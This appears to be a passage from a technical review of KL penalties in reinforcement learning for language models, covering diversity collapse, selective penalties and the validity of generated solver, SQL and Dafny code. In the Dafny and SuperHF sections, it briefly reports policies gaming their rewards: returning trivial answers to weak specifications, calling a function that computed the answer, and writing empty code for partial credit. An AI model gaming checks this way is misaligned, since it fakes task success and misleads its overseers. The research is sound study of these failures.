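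Indentation, brackets, simple assignments and ordinary loops hardly changed in probability. The large changes were in the choice of data structure, the functions that merge groups and the final formula. If RL changes programs in a similar way, a penalty on only the routine tokens would still allow RL to change the algorithm.

This is one example, and the changes came from a different prompt rather than from training. They also did not divide neatly into syntax and strategy, since the choice of input reader and the import of a standard library module changed considerably too. In solver code, strategy and syntax are probably harder to separate, because a new formulation often needs new commands. The device program in the optimisation experiment crashed where a new formulation needed new commands.

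Shan and colleagues use the measured change to scale the reward's effect on each token, without adding a KL penalty. If D is the change at a token, they multiply its update by D / (D + c), where c is usually the 75th percentile of D in the batch. The probabilities of routine tokens therefore change little in either direction. On LiveCodeBench, this weighting raised accuracy from 39.6 per cent with GRPO to 41.4 per cent, and adding a small bonus for varied attempts at unsolved problems raised it to 43.2 per cent. Training and testing used the same programming problems, with different test cases. The weighting might protect routine syntax without a reference model, but Shan and colleagues report only how many tasks were solved, not how often the code ran.

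### Penalising only the failures

A uniform penalty also discourages a policy from becoming more confident in correct answers. In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether applying the penalty only to errors would avoid this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and averaged the results over five mathematics benchmarks. In the table, pass@K uses 256 samples per problem on the three smaller benchmarks and 16 on the other two. All figures are percentages.

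| Training | Accuracy | pass@K |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 48.68 | 76.56 |
| KL penalty on all outputs | 44.53 | 75.07 |
| KL penalty on errors only | 46.79 | 75.05 |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.67 | 78.07 |

For this model, applying an ordinary KL penalty only to errors recovered about half of the accuracy lost with the full penalty, but training without a penalty was still better.

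Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty itself is too rigid, since it asks the policy to match all of the reference model's probabilities. Their alternative asks only that the policy keep enough probability on tokens the reference model considers likely. When an output fails, the method takes the reference model's eight most likely tokens at each position and removes the token that the policy actually wrote. It then computes

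R = (the policy's total probability for the remaining tokens) / (the reference model's total for them)

and maximises

( 1.05 · π(token) / π_old(token) − 0.1 · R ) · A

Because A is negative for a failed output, this lowers the probability of the token the policy sampled and raises R. If the reference model gives the remaining tokens a total probability of 0.45 and the policy gives them 0.09, R is 0.09/0.45 = 0.2. The policy can raise R by making any of those tokens more likely and does not have to match the reference model's proportions.

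The method is meant to revive good alternatives that training has suppressed, but it has difficulty reviving the rarest ones. It pushes each alternative in proportion to the policy's current probability for that token, so a token at 0.08 gets eighty times the push of one at 0.001. Accuracy gains over training without a penalty were also smaller on the other two models, at 0.9 and 0.4 points.

The eight-token list seems long enough for most mathematics. On 1,000 problems, it contained the next token of a correct written solution 97.5 per cent of the time. At that rate, a 200-token solution would still have about five tokens outside the list. The list might miss more tokens for a specialised solver interface, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

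Neither error-only method would do much to discourage an unusual command that works on the training problems but fails on harder ones. Most outputs that contain the command are correct during training, so they aren't penalized. Partial KL would still penalize the command each time it appeared.

### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

EXPO, the method of Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPO*, changes β with the policy's success. For each batch it uses

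β_batch = β · s(a)

where a is the share of correct outputs and s is a smooth function that rises with a and stays between two positive limits. When the policy fails most problems, they argue, the reference model is a poor guide and the penalty should be weak. When the policy succeeds, a stronger penalty should protect what it has learned.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, EXPO raised average pass@32 by 2.66 points over GRPO with a fixed penalty. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, from 63.33 to 76.67 per cent, which is four more problems out of 30. These gains do not come from the KL rule alone, because EXPO also favours training problems that the policy solves about half the time. This should also keep the accuracy of each batch nearer to one half, so β should vary less.

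EXPO's rule conflicts with the error-only approach, which applies the penalty only to failures. It also runs counter to the concern of He and colleagues, who found that a fixed β already gains weight as more prompts receive only correct answers. For optimisation modelling, the better rule probably depends on the kind of failure. The reference model may help correct a syntax error that crashes a program, but it may not help when the program runs and the formulation is wrong. The reward of Chen and colleagues already distinguishes these cases, so they could apply a penalty only to programs that crash, but none of these experiments did.

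### Fading the penalty or moving its reference point

The penalty can also shrink on a fixed schedule. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that reads hospital notes and assigns one of more than 700 billing codes. The researchers tried removing the KL term and also reducing β to zero along a cosine curve. They meant the decay to counter the growing weight of the KL term, which He and colleagues also described. A standard cosine curve keeps 85 per cent of the starting β after a quarter of training, 50 per cent at the midpoint and 15 per cent after three quarters.

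Decaying the penalty suits a policy that needs protection mainly at the start, when its updates are least reliable. It protects less against slow drift, because the penalty fades as small changes accumulate. A policy could produce valid syntax for most of the run and then start making more syntax errors near the end.

Another option is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, as *DeepSeekMath* does at the start of each outer iteration. If every round of training reached its optimum, the first two rounds would give

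π₁(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( 2r(y) / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". After n rounds, the policy would be the same as if it had trained once with β / n. In the earlier example with three kinds of program, one round at β = 3 leaves 17 per cent of programs broken, while three rounds leave 3 per cent. The two correct styles would keep their original odds of 12 to 1 throughout. In theory, then, refreshing the reference model weakens the penalty without giving up its preference among equally good outputs.

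In practice, training rounds end before the policy reaches the optimum, so each new reference model also inherits any drift. Suppose the probability of a faulty command has risen from 0.02 to 0.10 when the reference model is replaced. The command's log-ratio falls from 1.61 to zero, and the penalty then works against lowering its probability again. Checking the execution rate on unseen problems before each replacement would be a sensible precaution.

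### Different penalties for different tasks

The medical coding study, *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs*, also gives a reason to vary the penalty by domain. It lists sensitivity to the KL divergence as one way its task differed from mathematics. The researchers made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect and the KL penalty was the main restraint. But that doesn't fully explain the sensitivity, because Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained stably on mathematics without either restraint.

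The model's prior knowledge may matter more. Medical records are private, so a general-purpose model has seen few of them, and this model learned the billing codes in a supervised stage shortly before RL. Knowledge learned from few examples may be easier to damage. The same could be true of Gurobi's specialised commands.

Setting β by domain is simple in mixed training because each prompt's task is known before the policy generates a response. The evidence so far suggests a weak penalty for mathematics and a stronger one for solver code. However, the stronger penalty would restrain the reasoning before the code as much as the code itself, which Partial KL is designed to avoid.

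### The costs of being selective

Penalising some segments and not others works only if the training program can find the segments. Chen and colleagues could rely on tags, which their reward encouraged, but an output with a missing or misplaced tag has no clear boundary between penalised and unpenalised tokens. If the program treats all text as unpenalised reasoning until it finds the tag that marks the end, an output without that tag receives no penalty.

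Most of the selective methods also have more settings to tune. SENT has two thresholds, two coefficients, and the number of stages into which it divides the training problems. Anchored Policy Optimization is sensitive to its settings. Changing its factor of 1.05 to 1.00 or 1.10 lowered average accuracy by over 1.4 points, which is most of its lead over training without a penalty. Wang and colleagues appear to have compared these settings on the same benchmarks as the main results, which may make the chosen version look slightly better than it is. Nearly all the methods still need the reference model during training, so they do not save the memory and computing time that led *Magistral* to drop the penalty.

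Some selection rules change what the penalty measures. The average penalty at a position is a KL divergence only if the decision to penalize that position doesn't depend on which token the policy samples there. Selection by segment or by entropy can meet this condition, but selection by a token's own probability or by the final outcome does not. A penalty that fails the condition can still restrain the policy, but the exact optimum and the results on estimators no longer apply to it directly.

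Finally, a penalty on the code cannot correct the reasoning, because the reference model calculates the probability of each code token given everything the policy has already written. In the delivery problem, the model trained without a penalty left the choice between vans and electric vehicles out of both its reasoning and its equations. Given the same incomplete reasoning, a reference model would probably omit the constraint too, so the penalty for leaving it out would be small. Partial KL can therefore keep the code close to what the reference model would write even when the reasoning has set up the wrong problem.

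## First point of dispute: does dropping the penalty raise diversity?

Chen, Xia and colleagues say that their policy explored more broadly without the KL penalty, although they did not measure diversity. *DAPO* drops the penalty so that the policy can move far from its starting point. Several theoretical papers predict that without a penalty a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike, and most experiments support that prediction. However, policies trained without a penalty learn to solve some problems that the starting model could not, so novelty can rise even as per-prompt diversity falls.

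### Two effects inside one penalty

Juneja and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts:

−KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + E[ log π_ref(y) ]

H(π) is the entropy of the policy's outputs, and E is an average over those outputs. The first part rewards variety and the second rewards outputs that are likely under the reference model, so dropping the penalty removes both rewards.

In the earlier example of ten methods, the reference model uses one method 91 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 1 per cent of the time.

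| Policy | Entropy | Average log π_ref | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference model | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Uses all ten methods equally | 2.30 | −4.15 | −1.85 |
| Always uses the favourite | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Always uses one of the rare methods | 0 | −4.61 | −4.61 |

If all ten methods give correct answers, the penalised objective is highest when the policy keeps the reference model's proportions. The penalty is then far larger for an even mix than for using only the reference model's most common method. Without the penalty, all four policies score equally well, so the objective allows an even mix without favouring it. The result then depends on how training moves the policy among equally good options.

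### How equally good answers become unequal

Suppose that a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. REINFORCE, in its simplest form, keeps a score θ for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ exp(θ_j)

After the model samples answer i with reward r, the training update adds η · r · (1 − p_i) to that answer's score and subtracts η · r · p_j from the score of every other answer j. This example uses a step size η of 0.5, much larger than usual, to make the changes visible.

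If the first sample is A, its probability rises to 0.62. Two more samples of A raise it to 0.71 and then 0.76. If the second sample is B instead, A's probability falls to 0.47. Which answer becomes more probable therefore depends on chance.

Once A's probability has reached 0.90, another sample of A raises it only to 0.91, while a sample of B cuts it to 0.79. But B now appears only once in ten samples, and the average change in the log-odds of A over B is exactly zero. The policy still tends to end up near one extreme, because it rarely samples an answer that has become unlikely and so has few chances to make that answer likely again.

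In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) consider a more general case, with any number of correct answers that earn 1 and one wrong answer that earns 0. They present a theorem that, without a KL penalty, both REINFORCE and GRPO eventually give all the probability to one correct answer. While the policy still makes mistakes, the most probable correct answer also has a systematic advantage. Under REINFORCE, a correct answer's score rises at each step by an average of η times its own probability times the probability of the wrong answer, so an answer with a probability of 0.30 gains three times as much as one with 0.10.

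The theorem assumes a small step size, unlimited training, exactly equal rewards and a separate score for every answer. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so reinforcing one solution may also make a similar one more likely. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps, and the theorem does not establish how quickly the collapse happens.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It requires the leading answer to pull ahead at some minimum rate, but that answer's average advantage shrinks towards zero as the wrong answer disappears. In the two-answer example, the advantage is zero from the start. The policy might therefore switch from one correct answer to another even after a long time, so the claim that it settles permanently may be too strong. The weaker prediction, that one answer will dominate most of the time, still seems right.

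The last stage would be especially slow under GRPO, because a group of answers that are all correct produces no update. If the wrong answer has a probability of 1 per cent, only about one in thirteen groups of eight answers contains a mistake.

Dang and colleagues also prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the correct answers keep their starting proportions, as in the exact optimum. The penalty can therefore prevent collapse, but it cannot spread the correct answers more evenly than they were before RL. They did not test this by training language models with and without the penalty.

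### A planning task with the penalty on and off

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the KL penalty on a very small model. They reduced planning to finding a route through a network of 100 points with one-way links. They first trained a one-layer transformer on random routes, ten for each training pair of points. They then trained it with RL, using a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one.

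The researchers measured diversity by sampling 100 routes for each pair and counting the different correct ones. Without the KL penalty, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs, and the number of different routes kept falling until one per pair remained. As diversity disappeared, further training lowered accuracy on new pairs. With the penalty, the model kept finding many routes, but its training accuracy stayed below 100 per cent. Stronger penalties gave more diversity and lower accuracy.

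Their theorem about diversity is weaker than the collapse theorem. It shows that if the policy no longer makes mistakes, an update on average never brings its choices closer to an even spread over all valid next steps. The two-answer example is consistent with this, since the first update moves the policy away from equal probabilities whichever answer it samples.

This is clear evidence against dropping the penalty raising per-prompt diversity, but the reward may exaggerate the decline. A correct route receives a reward of 1 even when every sampled route is correct, so random updates continue after the model has stopped making mistakes. GRPO and *DAPO* make no such updates, so diversity should decline much less with them once accuracy is perfect.

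Wang and colleagues also show that, with the penalty, training converges to a version of the exact optimum described earlier. In this version, each next step's chance of leading to a valid route replaces the reward, and the policy may give some steps zero probability. If the starting model seldom takes a valid step, the penalty helps keep that step from disappearing but also limits how common it can become. They conclude that the penalty preserves useful diversity only if the starting model is reasonably capable.

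### Why removal could still lead to new answers

The argument that dropping the penalty raises diversity starts from how unevenly reverse KL penalizes different outputs. In the ten-method example, the penalty for always using a rare method is about fifty times the penalty for always using the favourite. Reverse KL therefore holds the policy to the reference model's modes, which are its most probable kinds of output.

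This matters most when the usual method fails. Suppose the usual method gives a wrong answer and one of the rare ones gives the right answer, which earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.005, the penalty for switching to the rare method is only 0.005 × 4.61, or about 0.02, so it would hardly prevent the change.

If the algorithm sums the penalty over tokens, long reasoning can incur a much larger penalty. At the same β, a solution of 10,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02 incurs a penalty of 1, as large as the reward. Removing the penalty could then let the policy adopt a way of reasoning that had yielded no net reward.

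But the policy must first sample the new method. With eight samples, a method that the policy uses 1 per cent of the time has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing at least once. Removing the penalty does not change that chance at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same. It can only let the policy's use of a successful method grow faster after the method has been sampled. The policy may then come to use that method every time, which would increase novelty without increasing per-prompt diversity.

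### Experiments on database queries and mathematics

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, compared these alternatives on full-sized language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write SQL database queries. They tested it on new Bird questions, on Spider, a second SQL dataset, and on mathematics, which the RL training had not covered.

Two of their runs form a nearly ideal comparison. Both used *DAPO*'s higher clipping limit and its filter that removes prompts with uniform results, but one had no KL penalty and the other had a reverse KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. Other runs used forward KL or Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. JS divergence measures how far each of two distributions is from their average.

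All figures in the table are percentages. A greedy answer is a single answer that uses the most likely token at every position. The mathematics column averages six benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@8 | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
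| No KL | 60.0 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 70.5 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Dropping the reverse KL penalty lowered pass@16 by almost 3 points on Bird and about 4 points on Spider. Single-answer (greedy) accuracy was unchanged on Bird and almost the same on Spider, so the lower pass@16 scores suggest that the samples became less varied. On mathematics, however, the policy trained without the penalty scored about 4 points higher. About two fifths of that lead came from OlympiadBench, a set of difficult competition problems.

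Both policies still had a much lower pass@k than the starting model. On Spider at k = 16, reverse KL prevented only about a quarter of the drop. Li and colleagues trained each SQL policy three times and selected the run with the highest pass@16 on Bird, so the Bird scores are probably slightly inflated for every method.

They also trained two models on mathematics. The table gives pass@k averaged over seven benchmarks, again with k between 8 and 64.

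| Starting model | Before RL | No KL | Reverse KL | Forward KL | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 51.8 | 49.6 | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 | 70.7 |

Compared with no penalty, reverse KL made no difference to average pass@k for the Qwen model and lowered it by about 2 points for the Llama model. These results do not support a general rule that a reverse KL penalty preserves diversity or that removing it raises diversity.

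The comparisons in earlier sections also disagree. Pass@k was higher without a penalty in the Anchored Policy Optimization experiments, but higher with the corrected penalty of Yao and colleagues. Pass@k also rises when each attempt is more likely to be correct, so these differences do not measure diversity alone.

*SuperHF* (2023) measured the similarity of outputs more directly. Its method trains a LLaMA model on human preferences by supervised learning rather than RL. In two runs that differed only in the KL penalty, the model trained without it earned a higher reward but wrote very similar completions. With a coefficient of 0.35, similarity barely changed from its level before training, and the reward was slightly lower. The reward came from a learned model of preferences, so the policy may have found one kind of answer that the reward model scored too highly. A policy has less opportunity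 to collapse in this way when the reward comes from a mathematics checker.

### Why forward KL and JS divergence did better

The forward KL and JS runs by Li and colleagues changed both the direction of the penalty and the problems it applied to. Before training, they sampled eight answers per problem from the starting model. They set aside problems that the Llama model solved at least six times, or the Qwen model at least seven, and kept correct answers to them. During RL, these easier problems contributed only the divergence term, while the harder ones contributed only the reward, with no KL penalty.

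For forward KL, the divergence term is

E_ref[ log π_ref(y) − log π(y) ]

averaged over answers from the starting model. Those answers are fixed, so training can lower the term only by making them more probable. The policy therefore keeps practising its old correct answers while it learns from the reward on harder problems. This probably explains much of the method's success, and the experiment does not separate it from the effect of the divergence itself.

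The name "reverse KL" may also be misleading. Li and colleagues say that their reverse KL run followed the standard GRPO implementation. If it used GRPO's usual k3 estimator in the loss, its average gradient was that of forward KL at each token. The two runs would then differ more in whose answers they used than in the direction of KL, since the reverse KL run applied its penalty on the policy's own new samples and the other run rehearsed the starting model's correct answers.

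In another version, the researchers applied JS divergence and the reward to all 8,958 problems. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6 per cent, above the starting model's 75.0, and on Spider it reached 90.3 per cent. Greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4 per cent, lower than without a penalty. The researchers warn that some of this variety may be noise, because the method also trains on lucky answers to problems that the starting model usually gets wrong.

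They also built a model that wrote SQL in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question from it after RL. Most answers used a single style with reverse KL, while the model kept more of its styles with forward KL. They do not describe a run without a penalty, so this test cannot show whether dropping reverse KL would have helped.

A small difference in success between styles could explain the collapse. Suppose that two styles start out equally common and have average rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and that the policy can choose a style but cannot improve the success rate within it. At β = 0.01, the optimum under reverse KL favours the better style by

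exp( (1.0 − 0.9) / 0.01 ) = exp(10)

or about 22,000 to 1. Under forward KL, the optimum is

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / ( c − r(y) )

where c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the same example, the better style gets about 95 per cent of the probability and the other keeps 5 per cent. Forward KL therefore preserves slightly inferior styles far better. If the two styles earned exactly the same reward, both penalties would keep them equally common.

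"Reverse KL" can also refer to RL training as a whole, since maximising the penalised objective minimises the reverse KL between the policy and the optimal distribution. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) apparently use the term this way in *Beyond Mode Collapse* when they blame reverse KL for GRPO's tendency to reinforce the first successful answer it finds. Dropping the penalty would not necessarily remove that tendency.

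### Whether a stronger penalty adds diversity

Experiments with human feedback give conflicting results on whether raising β makes outputs more diverse. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to summarise posts, a higher β lowered both summary quality and per-prompt diversity. This cannot hold for every value of β, because the model was more diverse before RL and a strong enough penalty would keep it close to that starting point. By contrast, *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity, and by more than raising the sampling temperature during training did.

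*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains why the effect of β varies. When two outputs have different rewards, a stronger penalty makes the optimal policy favour the better one less, which can preserve variety. If their rewards are equal, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions at every positive β. Many verifiable rewards give all correct answers the same score, so neither raising nor lowering β can make a rare correct answer more common relative to a frequent one.

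The usual penalised objective therefore has a narrow optimum whenever the reference model strongly favours one correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward to correct this. They raise the reward of good outputs that the reference model finds unlikely, by just enough to make all good outputs equally probable at the optimum. In the ten-method example at β = 0.005, each rare method needs a bonus of

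0.005 × log( 0.91 / 0.01 ) = 0.023

The bonus works because the KL penalty balances it. With β at zero, any extra reward for the rare methods would make the optimal policy give the favourite zero probability. This approach reportedly improved diversity in both language models and models that design molecules, without lowering quality.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. In this account, a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse, and researchers must tune it carefully. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so rare successes count for more. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse, though it can still keep the policy close to a pretrained model.

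Models can also become more diverse under a KL penalty when the reward encourages diversity directly. *UpSkill* (2026) adds a reward based on mutual information to encourage structured differences between responses. In one test, a Qwen model trained with this reward and a KL penalty, but with no reward for correct answers. Its pass@k rose from 86 to 90 per cent, about the same gain as without the penalty. The penalty also prevented a collapse that often occurred when a DeepSeek-R1 model trained without it.

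### New solutions, longer training and the starting model

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, provide the best evidence that novelty can rise while diversity falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with no KL penalty and tested it repeatedly during training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but a larger number that it had originally solved at least once could no longer be solved in 256 attempts.

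A problem can move in or out of this group by chance. If each attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of success, all 256 attempts will fail about 60 per cent of the time. The researchers analyse this sampling noise. They also found that training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the starting model's level on difficult benchmarks, which is further evidence that RL can produce new solutions.

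The length of training matters as well. The table averages their results on MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, in per cent.

| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| After 5 passes through the training set | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| After 20 passes | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Almost all the gain in pass@1 came in the first five training passes. Pass@256 fell during those five passes, and fell by about as much again over the next fifteen, so even the early stage does not show an overall rise in diversity. Researchers who look only at pass@1 could easily mistake new solutions for broader exploration, and would miss the later fall in pass@256.

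Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the loss to training on problems the model already solves some of the time. If the model has a 1 in 8 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 100 per cent. More training on the problem can make success more reliable, but it cannot noticeably raise pass@256 and may make the solutions less varied.

The study's own method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, trains mainly on problems with no observed success. Without a KL penalty, it kept pass@256 at or above the starting model's level on all four benchmarks. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more problems out of 30. The choice of training problems can therefore prevent an overall loss even without the penalty. The study has no run with a KL penalty, so it cannot show how much of the loss a penalty would have prevented.

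The quality of the starting model accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Before RL, the Llama and Qwen models that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics had similar average accuracy (20.0 and 22.3 per cent), but with many attempts the Qwen model solved about 10 percentage points more of the problems. A reference model is more useful for preserving diversity if it finds many different correct solutions, even if it finds each of them only occasionally. Yet a reverse KL penalty did not raise the Qwen model's average pass@k, so a better starting model was not enough to make this penalty useful.

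The reference model may also have lost much of its variety before RL begins. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model at different stages of supervised training on school mathematics. As training continued, the solutions became more alike in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic steps and meanings. A KL penalty towards a late version of that model would preserve its narrow range of solutions. A penalty towards an earlier version would preserve more variety, but any single answer from that version would be less likely to be correct.

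## Second point of dispute: does invalid output rise elsewhere, and can rewards prevent it?

In one other controlled comparison, on code generation, more programs compiled when training included a KL penalty, which agrees with the optimisation experiment. Most other tests of the penalty measure only how many problems a model solved. But models trained without a penalty have also learned to produce far more valid output than before, which supports a rival view that the reward or the checker should enforce validity. Chen and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with that view, because they already rewarded execution.

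### Comparisons with the penalty on and off

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPOCoder to train CodeT5, a small code model. The reward combined a signal from the compiler or unit tests with two measures of similarity to a known correct program, one comparing syntax and one comparing how data passes between variables. They also subtracted a KL penalty at every token, equal to β times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's. The compile rate was markedly higher with this penalty than without it, even though the reward already covered compilation.

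With the full reward, including the penalty, the share of Python methods that compiled rose from 52 to 98 per cent when the model had to fill in the last 25 tokens. The researchers credit the penalty with keeping the policy from writing short, trivial code, but the similarity measures would discourage that too. Gains depended on the starting model. The compile rate rose from 69 to 91 per cent for programs translated from Python into other languages, but only from 43 to 49 per cent for programs translated from C, which had few training examples.

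This supports the direction of the effect Chen and colleagues found, but not its size. The CodeT5 models in these experiments have at most 770 million parameters, and the reward compared their code with reference programs, which solver-based training does not do.

Other comparisons did not measure validity. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) reports training on short Python exercises with several limits on KL divergence and with none. Single-sample accuracy was 25.1 per cent without a limit and between 22.5 and 25.5 per cent with the various limits. The SQL experiments in the previous section also measured only whether queries were correct. Accuracy can stay level while many more programs fail, as the OptMATH results showed.

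Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared β = 0 with β = 0.005 on programming problems. They tested four rewards, each of which measured the policy's confidence in its own tokens without running the code. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench (per cent) and average answer length (tokens) at the end of the runs.

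| Reward | Accuracy, no KL | Length, no KL | Accuracy, KL | Length, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3 | 607 | 13.0 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9 | 8,100 | 12.7 | 1,038 |
| Trajectory entropy | 13.9 | 8,000 | 14.2 | 1,170 |
| Probability disparity | 13.3 | 8,180 | 14.1 | 1,170 |

All eight runs ended below their best accuracy, which ranged from 15.0 to 16.6 per cent. The penalty slowed the decline in some cases but did not prevent it. The benefit may be smaller than it appears in the first row, because the run with the penalty ended at step 80 and the run without it ended at step 200.

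In the other three rows, answers from models trained without the penalty grew almost to the limit of 8,192 tokens. An answer that reaches the limit may stop before its code is complete, so answer length is the comparison's closest measure of invalid output. But the main results, apparently from the same settings, show answers of only 731 to 1,049 tokens at step 100. The long answers may have appeared later in training or in different runs, so it is unclear whether the penalty changed the form of the collapse.

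These rewards make the experiment different from solver training. The token-entropy reward is highest when the policy is certain of every token, whatever the program does, so a policy that collapsed into repeating one word would earn the maximum, and the penalty has to work against that collapse. In the optimisation experiment, by contrast, the reward also discouraged failures. Jin and colleagues found no collapse when they rewarded passing real tests and used no penalty. Answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens, and accuracy reached 15.4 per cent at step 100.

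### Verified programs without a penalty

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny, a language in which each program comes with a formal specification. A compiler checks that the program builds, and a verifier then tries to prove that it meets the specification. Tan set the KL penalty to zero in every RL run, so the results can show whether validity improves without a penalty, but not whether it would have improved more with one.

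In the first run, a 7-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed verification, 0.1 for one that built but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification also received 0. Average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

These average rewards put limits on the build rate. Before training, at most 22 per cent of programs can have built with their specifications intact, because each program that did so would have earned at least 0.1. At the peak, at least 53 per cent must have passed verification, because if a share v passes, the average reward is at most v + 0.1(1 − v).

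Many of these successes were worthless. One problem's specification required only that the answer be zero or more, so the policy returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the policy called it.

Tan then removed problems with weak or leaky specifications. On the harder set, held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Reward on the training problems also fell, so the decline was not only a failure to generalise. It could reflect the drift that a KL penalty is meant to limit, but Tan had no run with the penalty to test this.

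A third run used a 30-billion-parameter model and allowed up to four attempts per problem, with error messages after each failure. The policy had to return its code as JSON. The reward was −0.1 for unreadable JSON, 0 for a program that did not build, 0.1 for one that built but failed verification, and 1 for success on the first attempt. Each further attempt reduced the reward for success by a quarter. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier carried a penalty of 0.5.

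The table gives the approximate share of attempts on held-out problems, in per cent.

| Outcome | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable JSON | 70 | 1–2 |
| Program builds | 5 | 67 |
| Program passes verification | 1–2 | 10 |

The policy solved 31 per cent of problems within four attempts. It used about 3.1 attempts per problem, so the verification rate per attempt is only 10 per cent.

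This is strong evidence that validity can rise a great deal without a KL penalty when the reward includes validity. But Tan used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and may have limited how far the policy moved. A third of the attempts still failed to build at the end.

Build failures became more common again late in training. Tan suggests that the policy was writing more ambitious programs, much as Chen and colleagues attribute their failures to exploration. But output fell from about 220 to under 130 tokens per attempt, which fits this explanation poorly. Tan also found that after a failed first attempt, over half of the training episodes collapsed to empty or nearly empty code. Some of these replacements did not build, so they could account for part of the late rise. An empty function body can also build and earn 0.1, an easy reward for a useless program.

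### Putting validity in the reward

In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write solver code, as Chen and colleagues did. Their method, OMSO (EVOM in an earlier version), gives a reward of up to 1 for the right tags in the right order and another 1 for a correct answer, but nothing for code that merely runs. They kept a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and did not try a run without one.

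The format reward levelled off early, while the reward for correct answers kept rising. Two mathematics graduate students examined 516 answers before and after training. Converted from percentages to counts, the results were:

| Type of error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code implementation | 56 | 37 |
| Objective | 67 | 65 |
| Constraints | 93 | 83 |
| Variables | 34 | 4 |
| No error | 266 | 327 |

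Implementation errors fell by a third without a separate reward for execution, probably because code that crashes cannot return the right answer. Errors in variables almost disappeared. In one example, a golf course needs at least 29 carts, but a program that allows fractions of a cart returns 28.57, which the checker rejects during training. Constraint errors fell by only 10, which could be due to chance. A reward based on answers therefore seems to do little about the kind of error that Chen and colleagues blame for their failures.

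A reward also cannot reinforce code that the policy never writes. When Guan and colleagues asked the starting model for programs for COPT, a less common solver, it solved no problems. After supervised training on 100 example programs, it solved 57.3 per cent of OptiBench, a set of varied optimisation problems, and RL then raised this to 62.8 per cent. Before the supervised training, a KL penalty would not have helped either, because the reference model could not write working COPT code.

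Training by imitation can also damage validity. Guan and colleagues trained a model to imitate Gurobi programs, then asked it to use another solver, OR-Tools. It solved none of the MAMO Easy problems, although its starting model had solved 53.8 per cent. The model trained with OMSO on Gurobi solved 84.8 per cent without any practice on OR-Tools. These figures measure accuracy, not validity, but a fall to zero on school-level problems suggests that hardly any of the imitation-trained model's programs were usable.

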